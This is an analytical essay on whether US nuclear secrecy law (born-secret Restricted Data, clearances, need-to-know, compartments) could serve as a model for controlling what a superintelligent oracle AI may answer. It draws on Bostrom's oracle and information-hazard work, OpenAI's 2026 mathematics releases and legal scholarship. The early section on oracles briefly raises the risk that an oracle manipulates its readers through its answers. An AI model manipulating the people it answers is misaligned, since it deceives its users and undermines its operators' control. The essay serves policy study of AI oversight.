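# Nuclear secrecy as a model for controlling the answers of a superintelligent oracle

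## Oracles, dangerous answers and how the United States classifies information

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and does not act in the world itself. A very capable oracle could give true answers that help a reader do great harm, so whoever ran it would have to decide who may receive which answers. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear weapons since 1946. The law treats a broad class of nuclear knowledge as secret, agencies give only vetted people access to it, and the government once went to court to stop a magazine from printing some of it. This system of secrecy is the closest nuclear precedent for the oracle problem, because both concern the control of knowledge. Officials and company heads now often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons, but most of them have warheads, materials or treaties in mind.

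### Oracles and information hazards

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, analysed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They wanted a way to use a machine more intelligent than any person without having to trust its goals. They judged that a system that can only answer questions might be safer than an unrestricted AI, because it has no direct means of carrying out a bad plan. They thought it could still be dangerous, in part because it could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out commands, and the "sovereign", which pursues broad goals on its own. He also worried that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended would give great power to its operator, who might misuse it.

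Secrecy might help prevent people from misusing an oracle's answers. Even an honest oracle with no aims of its own, kept in a guarded building without a network connection, must give its answers to someone to be useful. A reader with money, a laboratory and bad intentions could then use an answer to cause harm, even though the oracle itself cannot act.

Bostrom had already named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Corrections can reduce the harm done by false information, but not the harm done by a weapon design that works. Of the many types of hazard he lists, a few matter a good deal for an oracle. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes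 from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already public but that nobody with bad intentions had noticed. An oracle that gave general explanations and withheld the specifics would reduce the data hazard but might not reduce the other two. Even from a refusal, the questioner could infer that a line of enquiry is worth pursuing.

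### A case of answers outrunning their checkers

No superintelligent oracle exists, but one recent event suggests what it is like to receive a great many answers from a machine at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing new mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, as Hindustan Times reported, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive kind of chatbot session. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt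 to a single AI agent. That is close to how one would use an oracle, though the same article quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can run the model.

The manuscripts deal with number theory, algebraic geometry, theoretical computer science and neighbouring subjects, and nobody has suggested that they would help anyone build a weapon. They matter here because experts have been able to check them only slowly.

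Bostrom singled out mathematics in 2014 as a field where even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful, because a proof can be very hard to find yet simple to check mechanically. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But only about 42% of the main results OpenAI published came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which broke the argument of one and the construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

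A Lean certificate doesn't settle everything either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

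Mathematicians' understanding of the results has lagged further behind. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but could not understand the paper at all. Another of the results proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central question in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, the proof had still not passed checking in late November, and a number theorist whose work it had simplified said he did not know whether anyone understood it.

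However, the same Russian summary reports that researchers had by then verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced only that month with the help of its model Claude. It does not explain how they verified it. If the report is right, experts can check one important answer quickly when they all turn to it, but they cannot do that for several hundred answers at once.

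Dangerous answers are difficult to control because someone must judge what an answer makes possible, which may be harder than judging whether it is true. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that mathematical discoveries may find a wide range of applications and that responsible deployment therefore matters beyond mathematics. A reviewer who does not understand a proof will struggle to list its uses. But the reviewer may not need to understand it, because an official can often tell from a document's subject alone that it should be kept secret. American nuclear law sorts information by subject in this way.

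OpenAI has also begun to withhold an answer. In October it said that its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Their concern is accuracy, not danger, and they want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it.

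### How the United States classifies information

The United States classifies information at three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The level determines how carefully an agency must store a document and how thoroughly it must vet the people who read it. A document can become secret by two separate legal routes, and its level does not indicate which one applied.

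Most secrets are classified under an executive order, which is a presidential directive to the agencies. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern a subject on a list that includes military plans, intelligence activities and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is not classified until an official decides to classify it, however sensitive it may be. The order calls information classified in this way National Security Information, and it forbids agencies to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

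For nuclear information, Congress itself defined a category of secrets, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers, roughly, data on nuclear weapons, on producing the material for them and on using that material for energy. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, and lawyers and historians call such information "born secret". Removing it from the category does require an official decision. Restricted Data has the same three levels as other secrets, so a page may be marked Secret Restricted Data, which indicates both the expected harm from disclosure and the legal source of the secrecy.

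Suppose a privately owned oracle infers the position of a military unit from public photographs and also produces a warhead design. The executive order does not cover the inference about the unit, because no official has classified it and the government neither produced nor controls it. The warhead design falls within the wording of the Atomic Energy Act as soon as the oracle generates it, but whether a court would enforce the Act against the oracle's owner is unsettled. Neither the order nor the Act applies to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because a private company produced them and they contain no nuclear weapons data.

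Classification by executive order suits secrets that officials already hold. An oracle produces answers on request, often for people unknown to the government, and the questioner would already have an answer by the time an official had read it and decided whether to classify it. A rule that covers a described class of information in advance avoids this delay. The nuclear statute contains such a rule, which makes it, rather than the ordinary system, the natural starting point for controlling an oracle's answers.

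### The argument from the nuclear case

The case for copying nuclear secrecy rests on six premises, which its supporters seldom write out.

1. Some answers are dangerous whoever derives them, and lawmakers or operators can describe the class in advance. The Atomic Energy Act does this by naming subjects. An oracle's operator would need a comparable list for every field in which the oracle is capable, and the list would have to cover discoveries that no person has yet made.

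2. The keepers of the secret can hold its recipients to a small and trustworthy group. The nuclear agencies investigate people before admitting them. A company that sells answers to the public has a commercial interest in admitting as many as it can.

3. The secret then lasts long enough to matter. Nobody needs to leak it for it to fail, since a rival may find the same answer independently, and the rival may be another oracle. How long is long enough depends on what the defenders do with the time.

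4. Knowledge is what an attacker lacks. Someone who has the instructions but cannot get the materials, the equipment or the skilled staff is still unable to act, and in that case the scarcity of those things gives the protection and secrecy adds little.

5. Withholding costs less than it saves. The costs fall on researchers who would have put the answer to good use, on outsiders who would have caught an error in it and on people who needed it to prepare a defence.

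6. The law permits it. A company may generally decline to answer a question. A government that orders the company to decline, or forbids a user to repeat what the oracle told them, has to reckon with the constitutional protection of speech.

Secrecy would work only if the first four premises all hold. A perfect list of dangerous subjects doesn't help if the answers leak within a month, and a secret that never leaks doesn't stop an attacker who already had the knowledge and was short of material. The fifth premise concerns whether the benefits of secrecy would outweigh its harms, and the sixth whether the government may pursue it at all.

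Each premise has to hold for the oracle as well as the bomb, and it may hold for one but not the other. An oracle's operator can log every question and study the pattern of a user's requests, whereas no wartime laboratory could monitor its physicists' thoughts, so the operator might be better than the nuclear agencies at noticing a suspicious recipient. But if several companies own oracles of similar ability, independent discovery might be a much bigger problem than it is for nuclear secrets. The premises may also hold better in some fields than in others, because using a dangerous answer about computer security takes little more than a computer, while using one about nuclear weapons takes an industry.

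### Who makes the nuclear comparison and who doubts it

At a technology conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*. On 12 June, the US government had used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, to make Anthropic close access to its two most powerful models. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, connects Ratcliffe's remarks to that order.

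The heads of the two leading AI companies draw on different parts of nuclear history. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and colleagues called for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that monitors civil nuclear programmes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared AI chips to nuclear weapons at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). He has also compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb. Of the nuclear figures that AI executives cite, Szilard comes nearest to the problem of the oracle, because he urged his colleagues to keep their fission research out of the journals before anyone had built a bomb.

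An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 objected to most of this. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian, and the news site Minval carries a matching text in Russian. The essay argues that inspectors can track and count nuclear material far better than the components of AI, that private companies rather than states build AI, and that AI reaches into almost every industry while nuclear technology has fairly limited uses. It adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political will. It also questions how well nuclear control worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it.

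That last objection is the most damaging to the six-premise argument, although the essay directs it at treaties. If pressure, expense and luck account for much of the success credited to the nuclear order, they may also account for some of the success credited to nuclear secrecy. The point about industry-wide use is weaker against secrecy than against treaties. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes that point more sharply, arguing that reactors can run without the two processes that serve only bomb-making, whereas no separate mode divides peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. That is true of whole systems, but a secrecy rule applies to single answers, and it is easier to tell an answer about a warhead from one about a crop disease than to tell a peaceful model from a dangerous one. Answers between those extremes are harder to classify.

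In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the standard objections, including that AI is digital and hard to detect and that experts disagree about its risks, but concludes that the comparison is still useful. It gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, a set of ambitious proposals and a record of failures, and finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Her argument supports studying nuclear secrecy but gives no reason to copy it.

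Secrecy takes up a small part of the works she reviewed, most of which deal with treaties, inspections, strategy and safety regulation. Those that discuss it are mostly discouraging. In a 2015 study of Szilard, Katja Grace found that his efforts at secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded in 2022 that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as wartime Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe argued in 2021 that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

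## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists

The case for copying nuclear secrecy assumes that lawmakers can describe a class of dangerous answers before anyone has produced them. Congress did this for nuclear energy in 1946. Its definition is short and very broad, and officials still have to decide what it covers in particular cases.

### What counts as Restricted Data

Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* compares the 1946 and 1954 definitions of Restricted Data. The 1946 Act defined it as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the Army, decided it could publish without harming national defence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force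 with amendments, added weapon design and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". The new term covers plutonium and enriched uranium, and Congress chose it so that it could also include fusion fuel.

The U.S. Code also defines the smaller terms broadly. An atomic weapon is any device that uses atomic energy and is mainly intended as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The "design" of a weapon includes both the drawings and the research behind them.

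The word "all" makes the information born secret, because all data concerning any of the three subjects start out as Restricted Data. If a physicist working alone writes down a new result about warhead design, the page contains Restricted Data before any official knows about it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the data need not belong to the government or come from government research.

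Congress chose this broad scope after considering a narrower one. Senator McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the "related technical information". A witness told the Senate committee that in his experience the two ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". News broke early in 1946 that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic information in the United States and Canada, which strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act covered both kinds of information.

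So Congress could describe the class in advance, but only by naming subjects, without deciding which facts within them were dangerous. It also legislated in unusual conditions. Quist points out that for years after the war most American atomic information originated in government facilities, and that under the 1946 Act the government controlled everything from uranium ore to finished weapons. A rule that made new nuclear knowledge secret from the start therefore affected few people who were not already working under guard. Ordinary military technology came mostly from private firms, and the government had to act to classify it. A company that runs an oracle for paying customers is much more like those firms than like the wartime laboratories.

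### Leaving the category

The 1954 Act made information easier to release by letting the Commission declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defence and security. This left more room for judgement than the earlier requirement that publication do no harm. The U.S. Code also requires a continuous review of what can be released. The Department of Energy now has these duties.

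The 1954 Act also allowed officials to move some data into a second category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. This information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons rather than their design. It leaves the Restricted Data category when the Departments of Energy and Defense agree that the armed forces can protect it as they protect other defence secrets. Military personnel can then see it with an ordinary military clearance instead of the special one for atomic information. The government may not share it with another country except under a formal agreement. Since 2013 the two departments have been able to move design information back into the stricter category.

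Formerly Restricted Data is a useful precedent for an oracle because it falls between information limited to a few nuclear specialists and information open to everyone. Officials loosened the rules for one group of readers who needed the information for their work, but did not release it to the public.

### How officials apply the definition

The statutory definition would be too broad to work on its own, and the Department of Energy's main regulation on the subject, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), adds a second test. New information counts as Restricted Data only if it falls within the definition and its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The director of the department's Office of Classification makes this decision, called an initial determination. Until then, the department presumes that anything within the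 definition is secret.

The director has to consider, among other things, whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish, and whether publication would help an enemy develop countermeasures. The 2018 revision added whether release would assist terrorism.

Quist doubts that this approach fits the statute. He objected to an instruction in the department's earlier regulation, of 1998, that officials should not classify information if they significantly doubted the need to. On his reading, Congress had already classified everything within the definition. Officials could decide whether information fell inside it and could then declassify it at once, but they had no power to leave it unclassified merely because of doubt. For most practical purposes the result is the same, because harmless information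 ends up unclassified either way. The difference matters for an answer that no official has seen, which is already secret under the statute as Quist reads it but only presumptively secret under the regulation.

Most people who handle nuclear documents look the subject up in a classification guide and never make an initial determination themselves. The guide lists topics and whether each is classified, at what level and in which category. The people who apply the guides are called derivative classifiers, because their decisions derive from earlier ones. They need training, and they may classify only in fields where they have expertise. The department reviews its guides at least every five years.

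A guide can list only the topics that somebody has foreseen. A classifier who finds potentially classified information that no guide covers must refer the question upwards, ultimately to the director, and protect the document as at least Secret in the meantime. The minimum was Confidential until the 2018 revision, when the department decided that Secret was the safer assumption because most Restricted Data is classified at that level.

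When no rule covers an answer, an oracle's operator could copy this fallback by withholding the answer until someone with the authority to do so has judged it. Copying the guides would be harder. *Management of Restricted Data*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the current regulations), requires agencies to limit even an unclassified guide to people with a need to know. A company building an output filter, software that blocks dangerous answers, could not simply download the list of topics to block.

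### Offences and injunctions

Criminal provisions in the U.S. Code punish people for passing on or acquiring Restricted Data. The penalty depends mainly on the person's state of mind.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
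| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used in either way | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, and the staff of those contractors and licensees | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, two things: that the data are Restricted Data and that the recipient lacks authorisation | $12,500 fine |

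Creating Restricted Data is not an offence, but Quist observes that a person could lawfully create it and then have no right to keep it because they lack a clearance. Acquiring it without hostile intent is not an offence under these provisions either. Prosecutors have ten years to bring most of these charges.

The last offence in the table could matter a good deal to an AI company because it covers contractors of any federal agency, and the U.S. Code does not require that the data came from the contract. A developer that sells software to a government department might therefore break the law by knowingly disclosing Restricted Data to a customer, even if it had no reason to expect harm. But the developer would have to know, or have reason to believe, that the AI's answer was Restricted Data, and it could plausibly deny this if it had never seen the answer.

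The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Atomic Energy Act. The government used this power in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A magazine article exists for weeks before readers see it, but an oracle may deliver its answer seconds after producing it. An injunction would therefore have to cover the release of the model or a whole line of questioning.

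### Private work that the government classified

The department has rarely used its power over private work. Under its regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally decide, in writing, whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the notice need not give details of what has become secret. An inventor may therefore see a public notice about their work and still be unable to discuss the work.

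The first decision under this regulation came on 26 June 2001, when the Secretary of Energy determined that certain private information about SILEX was Restricted Data. SILEX uses lasers to separate isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ in mass. Uranium is enriched by separating its isotopes. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists at first called the case unique, but corrected himself after the director of the Office of Classification told him of at least one other, which involved "an AVLIS-like technology". AVLIS is another laser process for enrichment. A former director also recalled that the government had classified some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

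In other cases, private parties complied with the government's requests. Quist recounts that in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they did. *The Progressive* is the only private party that refused and was taken to court.

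The companies had commercial reasons to cooperate and were easy to find, because enrichment research takes laboratories and staff. In 1972 the Commission published a notice telling anyone who worked on isotope separation to report once they had demonstrated a process. Such a notice can work when people know they are doing enrichment research, but someone who asks an oracle a question may not know that the answer will concern enrichment.

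Aftergood distinguishes new inventions, such as SILEX, from disputes over articles that repeated or reconstructed information the government already held. John Aristotle Phillips's paper belongs in the second group. In 1976 Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, set out to design an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, to show that an average student could do it and that plutonium therefore needed better protection. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Quist's account of disputes over private nuclear work does not mention the case, so the formal basis for the government's action is unclear. The case is still the closest human precedent for an oracle, because Phillips had no access to secrets but produced something the government treated as secret by reasoning from published physics.

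### Whether a model's answer could be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, argue that the Act probably already applies to AI models. They reason that the Act covers nuclear weapons data whoever derives them and however they do it, so an answer that explained how to build a bomb would be Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from a public source. This reading of the statute seems right, since it does not require a human author. However, software cannot commit an offence. The department's regulation defines a "person" to include a corporation but not a machine, so the company that runs the model is the obvious defendant.

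Zhang and Henderson rely on the *Progressive* case for their point about public sources. The government argued there that the danger lay in presenting together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". An AI model that draws on millions of documents makes such combinations all the time. Their conclusion that there is a high chance of liability is stronger than their evidence supports. The case produced a preliminary ruling by a single trial court, which they accept does not bind other courts. The department's criteria also protect widely known information from classification, so a summary of textbook physics would probably remain unrestricted, and only a new synthesis would be at risk. Even then, a conviction would require proof of the developer's state of mind.

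Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company keeps its model on its own servers, where it can filter the outputs, only those outputs would be born secret. If the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, anyone can run it without the filter, and the weights themselves might be born secret from the moment training encoded the information in them. They add that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be.

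The statute gives some support for treating weights this way. Its offences cover any "instrument, appliance, note, or information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", and a file of weights from which a user can extract a bomb design arguably incorporates it. But this does not justify distinguishing closed models from open ones, because information is born secret regardless of who can see it. If training puts Restricted Data into the weights, the data is there even if the weights stay on a company's private servers and a filter screens the outputs. The company would then possess Restricted Data without clearance. The distinction makes more sense if it concerns communication, since a company that publishes weights hands over everything in them, whereas one that filters answers may hand over nothing secret.

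A model that has stored a design also differs from one that could work it out. Phillips needed only textbooks and his own brain to produce his paper, but nobody would have called either of them Restricted Data. If the ability to derive a secret made a model secret, the same reasoning would cover every competent nuclear physicist. On a narrower view, the secret comes into existence when the model generates the answer, and the weights of a model that only reasons well remain unrestricted. This view is easier to defend, but it would leave the most capable models outside the rule until they generated a secret answer. If their weights were already public by then, it would be too late to withdraw them.

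The developer's state of mind is the hardest part of the argument. Zhang and Henderson note that AI companies have repeatedly warned of this kind of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had warned a year earlier that the most advanced models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two or three years. It said those risks were now substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson also argue that the judge in the *Progressive* case inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the harmfulness of the article. By the same reasoning, a court might find that a developer who had warned of the risk had reason to believe its model's answers would injure the United States.

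The offence requires the developer to have reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. A company's general warning that its models might one day help a bomb-maker does not meet this requirement, because it is not about a particular answer to a particular customer, which the company's staff have probably never read. If a warning were enough, the law would also reward the wrong behaviour, since a developer that never tested its models or published its worries would be in a safer position than one that did both.

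This protection for careful developers has limits. If courts ask what a reasonable company would have believed, a company's silence about the danger won't help it much, since other companies' warnings are public. The "foreign nation" part of the offence is also easier to meet than the part about injury. It makes no exception for allies, so a customer who says that he works for a foreign enrichment programme may give the company enough reason to believe that the data will help a foreign nation. A filter could count against the company, because it shows that the company foresaw the danger, or in its favour, because it gives the company grounds to expect that the data will not get out. The strength of those grounds depends on how well the filter works, and Zhang and Henderson describe such safeguards as fairly porous.

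The clearest case would probably be a company that let its oracle go on giving out Restricted Data after the Department of Energy had told it about the problem, since it could hardly claim ignorance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance for developers, with particular attention to open models and to systems that can carry out research on their own. They also write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear power, could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs. But they end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might then do better to concentrate on later steps.

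### A civilian question about enrichment

Suppose that an American company with no federal contracts runs an oracle that it has trained only on public material. An engineer at a firm that makes isotopes for hospitals asks the oracle for a cheaper way to separate them. The oracle proposes an untried method that would also enrich uranium. Neither the engineer nor the company was looking for a way to do that.

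When the answer becomes secret depends on which rule applies. Under the Act's wording, an answer about the production of special nuclear material is Restricted Data as soon as it exists on the company's server, before the engineer has read it.

However, isotope separation has had an exception since the 1960s. Quist explains that researchers may work on new methods without classification until the work shows a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material". Laboratory research may take years to reach that point, but an oracle might propose a method and calculate that it would work on a useful scale in the same answer, which would then be secret from the start. If the oracle offered only a rough idea, the engineer could probably develop it freely until the results looked promising. It isn't clear whether a convincing calculation is enough to show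 reasonable potential or whether someone has to build something first.

The department's regulations suggest a still later date, because the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must sign off on classifying private information. Combined with the presumption of secrecy, this seems to mean that the answer is provisionally secret until one of them decides. Meanwhile, the answer is in the company's logs and on the engineer's screen, and neither the company nor the engineer has a clearance.

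Probably nobody has committed a crime yet. The company passed on the answer without hostile intent or reason to expect misuse, and the engineer acquired it innocently. Their legal position changes as they learn more. If the oracle added a note that the method might have weapons uses, the engineer would have a new reason for caution, and he might take a legal risk by emailing the answer to a colleague abroad. The note would be meant to make the answer safer, but it would increase his legal exposure.

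The company also needs to find out whether the answer is dangerous, and few people can lawfully tell it. Its own safety staff can read the logs, since reading without hostile intent is not an offence under the provisions above, but most of them could not judge a new enrichment method. If they send the answer to an outside physicist, they may be communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. Someone with access to nuclear secrets could judge it but might not be allowed to reply. The eCFR text forbids such people to confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification of suspected Restricted Data that they see in the open literature, because their comment could do more damage than the original. For example, if the engineer had posted the answer online, a friend with clearance could not confirm that it was accurate.

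That leaves the Department of Energy, whose classifiers would have no guide that covers a method invented the day before. The question would go to the director and then, because the information is private, to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. If one of them decided that the method was Restricted Data, the company would have to stop its oracle from giving the same answer to other customers. The engineers who adjusted the filter would have to learn the secret or work from a description so vague that the filter would also block a good deal of harmless chemistry.

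The statute works quite well for the first part of this example, because it covers a new method that no official had imagined, but it works badly for the rest. The definition can make an answer secret immediately, but only a few people could confirm that the answer deserves secrecy, and they work inside the government on a schedule unrelated to the oracle's.

### Pathogens and software flaws

No comparable law would make an oracle's answer secret from the moment it exists if it concerned a dangerous pathogen or a flaw in widely used software. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, described the Atomic Energy Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only American statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Other laws can restrict particular disclosures. People in neighbouring fields had tried voluntary measures, but these would not bind the owner of an oracle. Quist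 cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote that the National Security Agency, the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had tried to extend the "born secret" idea to cryptography by agreement with researchers. In August 2002 the American Society for Microbiology decided to screen papers submitted to its journals for information that someone could misuse.

A born-secret rule for oracle answers would have to define its subject, and naming a broad subject, as the nuclear rule does, works less well here. Enriched uranium and plutonium are specific materials with limited uses, so "the production of special nuclear material" covers a fairly small area of knowledge. But "all data concerning dangerous pathogens" would cover vaccines, diagnostic tests and much of hospital medicine. The drafters would have to separate basic knowledge from practical technique, which the Senate committee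 gave up trying to do in 1946.

A rule for the oracle's answers might do better to define the danger by what an answer would enable, on the model of the isotope exception. An answer about a pathogen could become secret once it gave a reasonable prospect of producing something more harmful than what already exists. But somebody would have to estimate that prospect for every borderline answer, so secrecy would no longer be automatic. The rule would also need to cover answers that combine public facts. Exempting nothing public may make a student's literature review illegal, while exempting everything public would miss the kind of new synthesis that worried the government in 1979.

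Software flaws raise a different problem, because a secrecy rule would often exclude the people who most need the answer. A company can repair its program only if someone tells it about the flaw, and its customers can protect themselves only if they know to install the repair. A useful rule would have to give the answer to the software's maker at once and end the secrecy soon after the repair, whereas Restricted Data is never declassified automatically.

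The drafters would also have to choose when the duty begins. A physicist who has had a dangerous idea already knows it, but an oracle's operator can hold an answer on the server before the user sees it, so a rule could forbid delivery until the answer had passed a check. The rule would then apply to the operator, which can read its own logs, and would not depend on what the user intended.

Someone would still have to check the answers. The Department of Energy wrote its regulation for a very small number of private firms with access to Restricted Data, and only two officials can make decisions on private work. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a single day. If one in a hundred answers on that scale needed the personal signature of the head of a government department, a backlog would form within a week, and the operator would have to choose between withholding useful medical answers and guessing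 which ones were safe to release.

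## Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

A complete list of dangerous answers would not settle who may read them. The nuclear agencies vet each person, decide separately whether that person needs a particular fact, and keep the most sensitive weapons data from most of the people they have vetted. The argument for copying nuclear secrecy depends on these measures keeping secrets within a small and trustworthy group. An oracle's operator could copy the vetting, at least for its own staff. Dividing knowledge into compartments is harder to copy, because the oracle would hold the contents of all of them.

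### How a person gains access

The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order that binds the department and its contractors, defines a clearance as an administrative finding that someone is eligible for access to classified information or nuclear material. An office must first justify the request for a clearance. The applicant, who must be an adult US citizen, completes a detailed questionnaire, and an authorised agency investigates their background. Department staff then compare the results with national guidelines that list areas of concern. If they have no information in those areas, they must approve the applicant. Otherwise they may write to the applicant for an explanation, obtain a credit report, arrange a mental health evaluation or consult counterintelligence officers. Contractors run many nuclear sites, but only a federal employee may make the final decision to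 grant a clearance.

People who need access to nuclear secrets apply for a Q or L clearance. In *How many people have Q Clearance?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2021) traces the name Q to a wartime form, the Personnel Security Questionnaire, whose initials became the names of the first three levels of access. The Atomic Energy Commission added L, for "limited", in the 1950s so that private firms could invest in nuclear technology. An ordinary Top Secret clearance does not include Q or L.

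| Permission | Restricted Data | Other classified information | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | All levels | Up to Top Secret | All categories, including the most sensitive |
| L | Confidential only | Up to Secret | The less sensitive categories |
| Top Secret clearance alone | None without a further briefing | Up to Top Secret | None |

Under the department's order, nobody may see classified information solely because of their office, position or clearance, even a Q clearance. They must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Even members of Congress and federal judges, who are eligible for every level without an investigation, must have a need to know. The order also forbids offices from requesting clearances merely to build a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work.

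Many people with a Q clearance learn few secrets. Mark Jensen, who worked for 38 years at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, commented under Wellerstein's article that virtually everyone at one reactor eventually had a Q clearance and that probably 95% of them never saw anything classified. This is one man's estimate, but it suggests that far fewer people know anything dangerous than hold clearances.

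The Department of Energy puts some weapons data in compartments called Sigmas, which require their own authorisation. Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 cover the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, as the title of the department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) indicates. Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices, the crude weapons that a terrorist group might try to build. According to the department's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), it abolished ten Sigmas in 2011 and an eleventh, Sigma 18, in August 2026. Sigma 18 held information that would help another country copy a proven American weapon. That information is still secret, and readers must still have a clearance and a need to know.

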